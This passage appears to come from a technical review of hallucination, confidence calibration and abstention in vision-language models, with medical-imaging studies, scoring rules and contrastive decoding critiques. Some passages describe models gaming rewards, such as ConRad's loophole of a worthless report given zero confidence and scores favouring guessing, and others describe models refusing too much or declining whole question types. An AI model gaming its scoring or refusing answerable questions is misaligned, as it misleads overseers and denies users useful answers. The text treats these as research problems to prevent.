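| 10 | 5,000 | 1.1 points |

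Using ten times as many photographs hardly reduces the uncertainty if there is only one prompt. Ten prompts and 5,000 photographs would be just enough to distinguish an improvement of slightly over two points from no improvement, and a one-point improvement would still be uncertain. A published gain of one or two points from one prompt and 500 photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method works beyond that test. Fabricated claims fell from 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to under 9% for the newer open models. That drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of photographs, but it was also measured with only one prompt.

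## Stating confidence and declining to answer

A radiologist who notices a faint spot on a chest X-ray may be unsure whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on, which is doubt about what is in the image. If the spot is plainly a nodule, the radiologist may still be unsure whether it is cancer or an old scar, which is doubt about what the finding means. If a colleague asks whether the nodule has grown since last year, no radiologist could answer from that X-ray alone.

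These doubts have different remedies. A sharper image may show that the spot is a vessel, and the patient's history may make a scar more likely than cancer. Only an earlier X-ray can show growth, so a reader without one should decline to say whether the spot has grown and, ideally, ask for the earlier image. The same doubts arise with everyday photographs, such as one of a medicine bottle. A reader may be unsure what a blurred label says or what an unfamiliar abbreviation means, and no photograph of the closed bottle can show that the right pills are inside.

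Some researchers ask a model to rate its vision and its reasoning separately. The ratings seem to depend little on what the model wrote about either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written analysis. The probabilities of the vision ratings stayed nearly the same in about 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve the model's confidence.

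### Calibrated, but no help in sorting

A reader is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = x) = x.$$

To measure departures from this, researchers sort $n$ answers into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps. If group $b$ has $n_b$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

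A low calibration error doesn't mean that the confidence helps anyone decide which answers to trust. Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on every answer | 95% on 50 answers, 65% on the other 50 |
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 45 of 50 and 25 of 50 |
| Calibration error | 0% | 10% |
| AUROC (right against wrong answers) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
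| Most answers one can accept with at most 10% errors | none | 50 |

A user can only accept all of Model A's answers or none, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident, but a user can choose to accept only its more confident answers, which are much more likely to be correct than the rest.

The last row of the table comes from a risk-coverage curve. Suppose a clinic accepts every answer with a confidence of at least $\tau$ and refers the others to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. The curve plots risk against coverage as $\tau$ changes.

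Vision-language models tend to be overconfident, and correcting this does little to help separate their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models questions about medical images, repeating each question 20 times, and used the agreement among a model's answers as its confidence. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%, and a version with a sixteenth of the parameters had almost the same gap (56% and 86%).

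Byun and colleagues then rescaled the confidences with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers. For the medium-sized models, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 24.3% to 3.8% on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and from 41.9% to 4.2% on open ones. The AUROC did not change, because the curve always rises and so keeps the answers in the same order. Changing that order requires new information, and adding signals from hallucination detectors raised the average AUROC by 5.3 points.

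If a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well, there may be no confidence threshold above which its answers are reliable enough to accept. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on whether single slices of brain MRI scans showed a tumour or gross abnormality. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 70% of those had a marked lesion. No threshold kept errors among the accepted answers to 5% or less for any model, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results. With a 10% error limit, answers could be accepted for 24.4% of slices with Gemma-4-12B and for 2.5% or less with every other model.

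A model's confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it answered "tumour" and 90.5% when it answered "no tumour", whether or not the answer was right. For these patients, a clinic that tolerated 20% errors could have ignored the confidence and accepted every "tumour" answer, which would have covered slightly more slices (52%) than the best confidence threshold (48%). On 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers, where every "tumour" answer counts as wrong, the same pattern made the model more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Lesion size also hardly affected confidence, though most models missed small lesions far more often than large ones.

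The labels may partly explain this result. Annotators outlined the lesions using several types of MRI image, and a lesion may not be visible in the one type that a model received. "No tumour" still counts as an error in that case, even though the model could not have determined the answer from the image. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for four models, using only large lesions and clear slices far from any lesion. They still found no usable threshold at 5%.

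### How radiologists express doubt

Radiologists usually express doubt in phrases such as "suspicious for" or "cannot be excluded". *The rules of actionable reporting* separates proper statements of uncertainty from hedging, which it describes as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists real uncertainty, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news among the reasons for vague wording, so a vague phrase doesn't always mean the radiologist was in doubt.

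The phrases also mean different things to different people. Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor (kappa between 0.10 and 0.35). The two groups' averages were similar for most terms, but radiologists ranked "suspicious" (8.2) above "probably" (7.8) and "possible" (6.9), while physicians ranked it (7.4) below "probably" (8.0) and "possible" (7.8). A radiologist who writes "suspicious" to raise the alarm may sound milder to a physician than one who writes "possible". Individual rankings varied even more, with radiologists ranking "compatible" anywhere from 1 to 10, though someone may have read the scale backwards.

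Even so, wording can carry a lot of information. Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, sorted 983 CT reports by their wording and checked which patients had appendicitis. It was present in 0.8% of patients with negative reports, 35.5% with indeterminate reports and 95.2% with positive reports. Some of the indeterminate wording was avoidable. Two radiologists reread the text of the 152 indeterminate reports, without the images, and decided that 33 of them really meant "no appendicitis", which was correct for 32.

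*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compares 2,662 chest X-ray reports with reports on matching CT scans. Findings were present more often than the radiologists' least confident phrases suggested, and less often than their most confident phrases did. For edema, a build-up of fluid, the paper recommends replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

Breast imaging goes further by tying its categories to probabilities. In BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, category 4 means a finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy, and category 5 means the chance of cancer exceeds 95%. Category 4 covers chances from 2% to 95%, so radiologists divide it into three, as *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4* explains. Anyone with biopsy results can check whether a category's cancer rate falls within its range. The table compares the ranges with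 the cancer rates in *Prediction for Breast Cancer in BI-RADS Category 4 Lesion Categorized by Age*, from Songklanagarind Hospital, and in *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, which covers lesions on MRI. The last column gives the spread across 18 studies, as reported in *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging*.

| Category | Official range | Songklanagarind Hospital | MRI lesions | Spread across 18 studies |
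|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 2–10% | 4.1% (20 of 488) | 14.2% (24 of 169) | 2.5–18.3% |
| 4B | 10–50% | 29.8% (57 of 191) | 41.2% (56 of 136) | 23.5–57.1% |
| 4C | 50–95% | 76.7% (69 of 90) | 77.2% (88 of 114) | 58.0–95.2% |

The categories keep their order in both samples, and only 4A on MRI falls outside its range. That is a good record, though a result can easily fall within a range as wide as 10% to 50%. A category can also be accurate on average but misleading for particular patients. At Songklanagarind, a 4B finding was cancer in 27% of women aged 36 to 60 but in 51% of older women.

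### Paying for honest confidence

Most tests reward guessing over admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Any guess that has a chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. Developers who choose and train models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

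Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A target of 90% means a penalty of 9 points. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) This makes it worthwhile to decline doubtful questions, but an answer reveals only that the model's confidence was above the target.

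To learn the confidence itself, one needs a proper scoring rule, under which a reader expects the best score by stating the probability it really assigns. In the logarithmic rule, a reader that states probability $q$ scores $\log q$ if its answer is right and $\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is

$$p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. Overstating and understating both cost points.

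### Radiology's Last Exam 2.0

The second version of Radiology's Last Exam, from summer 2026, scores confidence as well as diagnosis. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models read 200 cases, rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" earns zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to the radiologists', so its lower score must come from which answers it was confident in.

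The scoring rule discourages wild guesses, but it isn't proper. If a right answer at some confidence level earns $c$ points and a wrong one loses $c$, the expected score is

$$cp - c(1-p) = c(2p-1).$$

When $p$ is above one half, this grows with $c$, so the highest level always scores best on average. When $p$ is below one half, declining scores best. No value of $p$ makes a middle level the best choice. The table shows the results for a reader with a 60% chance of being right. It assumes that levels 0 to 4 are worth 0 to 4 points and correspond to the probabilities in the second column, which are invented for the comparison.

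| Level | Stated probability | Expected points, equal gain and loss | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.2 | **−0.67** |
| 2 | 75% | 0.4 | −0.73 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.6 | −0.98 |
| 4 | 99% | **0.8** | −1.85 |

When a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence gets a quarter of the points it could have had by claiming near certainty. Training a model to maximize this score would teach it to express only two levels of confidence, "certain" and "I don't know". A 50% threshold is also odd in medicine, where radiologists recommend a biopsy when the chance of cancer is only a few per cent.

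Models that behave very differently can also get the same total score. If the top confidence level is worth 10 points, a model could score about 760 by answering all 200 cases with full confidence and getting 62 wrong, or by answering 76 correctly with full confidence and declining the other 124. A hospital would use those two models very differently. The exam has a separate index of how well a model refers doubtful cases to a person, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on it.

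The Decoder reports that open models and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. It also reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, those models were giving some answers that had less than an even chance of being right.

The logarithmic rule subtracts infinitely many points for a wrong answer with a stated probability of 100%, so anyone who uses it has to cap the penalty. A model can also get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. One fix is to award a point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the confidence, so that a right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. The expected score is again highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so a model scores best by choosing the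 answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, used the logarithmic rule to train a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Their method, ConRad, works as follows:

1. The model, a compressed version of MedGemma with 4 billion parameters, receives the X-rays from an examination and the reason for it. It writes a report and adds a confidence from 0 to 10, which becomes a number $\hat p$ between 0 and 1.
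2. GREEN, the measure that counts matched findings and significant errors, compares the report with the radiologist's and gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1.
3. The model receives the reward $100\,[\,s\log\hat p + (1-s)\log(1-\hat p)\,]$. For a report with a score of 0.25, a confidence of 8 earns −126 and a confidence of 3 earns −57.
4. The training algorithm has the model produce several outputs for the same X-rays and makes those with higher rewards more likely.
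5. Only the tokens that state the confidence are adjusted by the training, not the report.

The last step closes the loophole in the logarithmic rule. If training also changed the report, the model could get a higher reward by writing a worthless report and giving it a confidence of zero.

A second version of ConRad adds a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether the radiologist's report supports the sentence. The table compares both versions with the same model when it was only prompted for its confidence.

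| | Prompted | ConRad |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports: calibration error | 64.2% | 10.6% |
| Whole reports: correlation of confidence with GREEN | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Single sentences: calibration error | 43.8% | 23.9% |
| Single sentences: AUROC | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues emphasize calibration, but the other two rows are better evidence that the model learned something. The reports had an average GREEN score of 0.25, so a model that gave every report a 3 would have a calibration error of only about 5%, half of ConRad's, but its scores would be useless to a radiologist. Likewise, 42% of the sentences had support, so a constant 4 would beat ConRad's sentence-level calibration by a wide margin. A constant score can't rank the reports, however, and ConRad made real progress at ranking them, though its AUROC of 0.63 is still closer to guessing than to reliable sorting.

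The ranking also agreed somewhat with human judgment. Three raters scored the sentences of 50 reports, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's confidence, up from 0.07 before training. On X-rays from a collection not used in training, the calibration error fell from 31.0% to 3.4%.

### Which signal to trust

Besides a model's stated confidence, researchers can use its token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers, or a probe of its internal states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that, in two small models given degraded images, token probability identified errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while stated confidence did no better than chance. Other comparisons have produced different results, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with how researchers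 measure confidence, even for the same answers.

Combining signals can also work better than using one alone. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues asked four models about each of 94 cases 20 times. They multiplied the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for that answer. This combined score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5, and it was the only measure that correlated significantly with accuracy in all four models. With only 94 cases, the estimates are rough (the 95% interval for Gemini is 0.73 to 0.92), and running each case 20 times takes a lot of compute.

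The broadest comparison, *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, June 2026), examines how a hospital could use such signals. It tests nine of these signals on five open models and three sets of medical questions. It looks for a threshold that would, with 95% confidence, keep errors to at most 20% of accepted answers on new questions of the same type. The table shows five of the nine signals on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, with results pooled across all five models.

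| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Answers accepted under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.659 | not applicable | 11.5% |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 0.646 | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Model's rating of its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 30.1% | 0% |
| InternalInspector, a probe | 0.681 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| BICR, a probe | 0.695 | 20.3% | 6.0% |

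The probe with the best calibration and the probe with the best AUROC both allowed fewer answers to be accepted than plain token probabilities did. Acceptance depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers, which calibration and AUROC, as averages, don't measure. The pooled figures understate what a hospital with one good model could achieve, because a single threshold had to serve models with accuracies from 47.5% to 72.3%. For each of the three most accurate models, the best signal allowed about half of the answers to be accepted, but no signal allowed any at a 5% error limit.

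The probes in the table were trained on everyday photographs. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to retrain BICR and the other half to set its threshold, the accepted share rose to 37.6%, compared with 6.8% when they used all 1,000 to set the threshold. Thresholds set without a statistical safety margin that met the 20% limit on the labelled questions exceeded it on new ones in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for thresholds set with a margin. Gemma-4-12B's 24.4% on brain scans has no such margin, so it is probably optimistic.

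A confidence signal may also not reflect whether the model used the image at all. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with unrelated natural ones and picked out the answers that never changed. Those answers were less accurate than the rest. No probe gave them lower confidence, even after retraining, so such a signal would offer little protection against mirages.

### Questions without an answer, and refusing too much

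Testing whether a model declines to answer when it should requires questions that can't be answered from the image. VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, contains many, because a person who can't see the screen may take a blurred picture or miss the object. MoHoBench has more than 12,000 such questions, written for this purpose. Some depend on context outside the image or rest on a false premise, and others are too vague or ask for an opinion. Most of the 28 models tested on MoHoBench often failed to decline.

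Declining isn't always the best reply to such questions. If someone asks for the colour of a fork that isn't on the table, the helpful answer is that there is no fork. "I don't know" would be too cautious, because the image is enough to tell. Questions of opinion reveal little about whether a model recognizes the limits of an image.

The usual objection to rewarding abstention is that a model can lower its error rate by refusing too much. The Decoder reports that the hallucination rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 nearly halved because the model refused more often. Whether that was progress depends on how many of the refused questions it would have answered correctly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which keeping hallucinations below 5% on questions about whether objects exist required abstaining on more than 80% of claims.

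ConRad gives a concrete idea of the price. Bani-Harouni and colleagues removed every sentence below a certain confidence and checked how many of the remaining ones the radiologists' reports supported:

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or higher | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

At the strictest setting, less than 1% of the sentences remained, and more than a third of those still had no support. The GREEN score of the remaining text fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The researchers recommend marking doubtful sentences for a radiologist to check instead of deleting them.

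Excessive refusal is easy to detect if a test also includes answerable questions. In signal detection terms, declining an unanswerable question is then a hit, and declining an answerable one is a false alarm. Suppose one model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 60% of answerable ones, and another declines 70% and 5%. The first looks more honest on a test with only unanswerable questions, but the second is better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, with a $d'$ of 2.2 compared with 1.0.

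For ordinary questions, the risk-coverage curve also distinguishes selective refusal from random refusal. Refusing at random lowers a model's coverage without making it more accurate on the questions it still answers, so its curve stays flat.

A model can still improve its curve by refusing whole types of question, without judging the particular image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of the SLAKE questions alone. It predicted which answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, better than any of the nine original signals. A model that refuses by question type might learn to decline every question about lesion size, even when the lesion is easy to measure. To catch this, a test can pair each question with two images, one that shows the answer and one that doesn't, and give credit only if the model answers for the first image and declines for the second.

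A reply about a photograph can often report what is visible and decline to guess the rest, as in "There is a handle under the napkin, but I can't tell whether it belongs to a fork or a spoon." A test that sorts every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know" has no good category for this one, although it is the most useful reply possible.

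## Training and decoding methods that aim at truthful descriptions

Developers can try to make a model's descriptions more truthful through decoding or training. Decoding methods change how software picks each token from the model's probabilities, without changing the model. Training methods change the model itself, using examples, comparisons between better and worse descriptions, or rewards. Papers on both usually report fewer fabrications, but this doesn't always mean that the model reads images more accurately, because it can also fabricate less by answering yes less often or by writing less.

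A method should therefore pass three checks:

1. Discriminability ($d'$) rises on yes-or-no questions. A change in criterion alone doesn't count, because a developer can get that by moving the cut-off on the token probabilities.
2. Descriptions of the same length mention at least as many real objects as before.
3. The gain survives on new photographs and on rare objects. POPE and CHAIR both rely heavily on the 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO, so a method can do well on them without working elsewhere. DO-Bench suits this check better, because Wang and colleagues ask about 66 kinds of out-of-place object and 77 kinds of missing one.

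### Subtracting the guess from a noisy image

The best-known decoding method is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. It is based on the idea that a model relies more on its language prior when the image is hard to see. In one of their examples, as they added random noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less likely and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green".

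VCD runs the model twice for every token, once with the image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$. It then subtracts the second prediction from the first:

$$P_{\text{VCD}}(w) \propto \exp\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(w \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(w \mid v')\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Leng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which means the formula squares each token's probability given the clear image, divides it by the token's probability given the noisy image, and rescales the results to sum to one.

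The model's predictions from the noisy image also reflect sensible expectations, for instance about grammar, and subtracting those can promote absurd words. VCD therefore applies a plausibility cutoff, which discards any token whose probability given the clear image is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely token. The usual value of $\beta$ is 0.1.

Suppose a photograph shows a plate, a knife and a glass but no fork, and the model has written "a plate, a knife and a". With invented probabilities for three possible next words, the calculation goes as follows:

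| Next word | Clear image | Noisy image | After subtraction | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 52% | 70% | 32% | 37% |
| glass | 44% | 29% | 55% | 63% |
| teapot | 4% | 1% | 13% | 0% |

The subtraction moves "glass" ahead of "fork", but it also more than triples the probability of "teapot". The cutoff is a tenth of 52%, or 5.2%, so it removes "teapot".

This works only because the noise made "fork" more likely and "glass" less likely. More generally, *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the method favours the true word over the false one only if distorting the image lowers the true word's logit more than the false word's. For a version that removes the image altogether, *BTS* (Shin, 2026) calculates that the true word's relative gain, multiplied by $\alpha$, has to exceed the false word's lead. In the table, "glass" gains 0.71 on "fork" in log-probability and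 has to overcome a lead of 0.17.

The condition can easily fail. If the model mistakes a spoon's handle for a fork's, the word "fork" comes from the image. The noise hides the handle and makes "fork" less likely, so the subtraction may strengthen the error.

Leng and colleagues reported large gains. On the random POPE questions, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. The published precision and recall imply that its $d'$ rose from 2.14 to 2.38. But their baseline used sampling, which picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a model that gives "no" a 91% probability still answers "yes" about 9% of the time. The natural baseline for a yes-or-no question is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

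### Gains without better sight

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that VCD and similar methods score higher on POPE because of the cutoff and a push towards "yes", both of which are unrelated to hallucination.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the cutoff's effect with a question about a cell phone that isn't in the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cutoff is a tenth of the higher probability, or 9.1%, so it removes "yes" and leaves only the correct answer, which makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding. To isolate this effect, they tested the cutoff without any subtraction on questions about GQA, another collection of photographs. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models and three types of question. (They report about 2.5% in the text, which doesn't match their table.) For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cutoff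 alone raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 75.1% to 76.3%, close to VCD's 76.4%, but it accounted for only a little over half of VCD's gain on the random questions.

VCD pushes answers towards "yes" even with greedy decoding. The noisy image made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often, although Leng and colleagues had expected it to bring out hallucinations. The model's share of "yes" answers on the random COCO questions fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. Because VCD subtracts this tendency to say "no", it makes "yes" more likely. This helps on COCO, where the model says "yes" too rarely. On the adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, VCD raised that share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

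Yin and colleagues then tried two sham treatments that should not improve perception. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows the results of both for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random COCO questions. It also includes Self-Introspective Decoding (SID), which replaces VCD's noisy image with a run that keeps only the least informative visual tokens. The last four columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of yes answers.

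| Method | Accuracy | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| SID | 87.9% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 | +0.42 |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| Sham: close calls become yes | 89.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | +0.35 |

All four treatments raised accuracy, but none raised $d'$. The decline in $d'$ may be partly an artefact, since a more lenient criterion lowers it when the distributions for present and absent objects differ in width. Comparison with a sham treatment that turns close calls into "yes" avoids this problem. The sham treatment only moves the cut-off on the token probabilities, so its result lies on the unaltered model's ROC curve. At almost the same false-alarm rate, it found 83.8% of the objects and SID found 80.3%, so SID did worse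 than a simple change of criterion. VCD found slightly more objects than the sham treatment but produced many more false alarms.

Captions did not improve either. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a fabricated object 21.6% of the time with greedy decoding, 25.4% with VCD, and 24.9% with SID.

One of Leng and colleagues' results doesn't fit the second part of this critique. For InstructBLIP, VCD left hits at 79% and reduced false alarms from 17.8% to 10.3%, which a push towards "yes" can't explain. But the baseline used sampling, so the cutoff may account for much of the improvement.

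### The critique on newer models

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the critique in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They included two newer open models and asked all three models for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. The table gives the share of captions with a fabricated object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
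|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model, and it needs no second run. On the two newer models, the cutoff alone also beat both complete methods, so the subtraction seems to have made results worse. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtracted values with random numbers of similar size for LLaVA-1.5-7B, fewer captions contained fabrications than with VCD (51.4% against 57.2%).

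They also examined 257 POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered yes. A useful correction would make "yes" less likely for these questions. VCD made it more likely for 96.5% of them, and by nearly as much on average as for correct yes answers. Adding the same constant to the log-odds for every question gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods tested.

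SID raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.11 for correct yes answers and by 1.61 for false ones. This result is less negative than Bendre and colleagues suggest, because a method that raises correct answers more than false ones could improve discriminability once the cut-off is moved back. They count it as a failure because both went up. The effect was weak, however, since whether an answer was true explained less than 3% of the variation in the shifts.

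### A partial reply

Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but show that it doesn't apply equally to every contrastive method. For CONCOR, they asked models to choose the one object out of five that was in a photograph. Since the models weren't answering yes or no, they couldn't score better by shifting their criterion for answering "yes". The four methods tested differ in what they subtract. VCD uses a noisy image, ICD a misleading instruction, and SID and AvisC altered visual tokens.

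The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 such questions, at the usual strength and at three times that strength. The last columns cover separate yes-or-no questions from POPE, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Choice of five, $\alpha = 1$ | Choice of five, $\alpha = 3$ | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 71.1% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 8.1% | 2.05 | +0.37 |
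| VCD | 69.2% | 63.3% | 76.6% | 10.4% | 1.99 | +0.27 |
| ICD | 77.5% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 7.0% | 2.08 | +0.43 |
| SID | 81.5% | 77.2% | 78.3% | 8.9% | 2.13 | +0.28 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 87.2% | 76.0% | 7.0% | 2.18 | +0.38 |

AvisC passes the check on discriminability because it raised hits and reduced false alarms without shifting the criterion. In the five-option task, it corrected 255 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. VCD corrected only 62 and changed 100 right answers to wrong ones, and it did worse when strengthened. SID has slightly higher overall accuracy on POPE than AvisC (84.7% versus 84.5%), but AvisC has the higher $d'$.

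That is good evidence that contrastive decoding can do more than move the criterion, but weak evidence about current models. CONCOR covers four versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, and its photographs and labels come from COCO.

The result also can't be carried over to descriptions, because a decoding method changes all the words, not only the names of objects. Chen and colleagues found that the contrastive methods made captions more descriptive. They then had a model continue captions from either a plain opening or one with extra descriptive details but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long, but 20.0% contained fabrications after the plain opening and 31.7% after the descriptive one. A method might therefore correct one object but cause a fabrication in the next sentence by making the style more elaborate.

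Shin also found that results differed between short answers and captions. On the adversarial POPE questions, subtracting the prediction made with no image raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 83.6% to 84.5%, while subtracting the prediction made with a noisy image lowered it to 80.7%. Neither method reduced fabrications in captions. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, nevertheless presents contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

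Another approach leaves the probabilities unchanged and chooses among captions that the model would write anyway. Zohrabi and colleagues do this with HaloProbe, their detector of fabricated objects, by keeping several partial captions at once and continuing those whose objects the detector rates as most likely real. They report fewer fabrications than with methods that alter the model's attention. Those methods can also make the text repetitive and less fluent. The approach depends on the detector, though, and a detector that relies on an object's position in the caption would favour captions that stop early.

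### Examples with absent objects

If every question in the training data is about something in the picture, a model can learn to answer yes without using the image. One remedy is to add questions about absent objects, as LRV-Instruction, an early dataset of this kind, does with its "negative instructions". For a picture of a table without a fork, the question might be "What colour is the fork?" and the answer "There is no fork on the table".

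The model can also adapt to such examples without getting better at using the image. Suppose the share of training questions whose answer is yes falls from 90% to 50%. A model can adjust by lowering its log-odds of "yes" by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ on every question, which changes only its criterion for answering yes. The choice of absent objects matters too, since a model can learn from text alone to answer no when asked whether there is an elephant on a dinner table.

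Some tests already use paired images, and training on them prevents both shortcuts too, because the same question has a different answer for each image in a pair.

Training data also need examples in which the model should not object. Without them, it may start refusing valid questions, as happened in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) left false claims out of a third of their 2,728 training and test items so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting everything.

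### Learning from corrected descriptions

Preference training uses pairs of descriptions of the same image, one better than the other. In RLHF-V, an early example, people corrected the false segments of a model's descriptions, and the corrected version served as the preferred one.

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization. For an image and a prompt, let $y^+$ be the preferred description and $y^-$ the rejected one. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a description, and $\pi_0$ the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The training minimizes the loss

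$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

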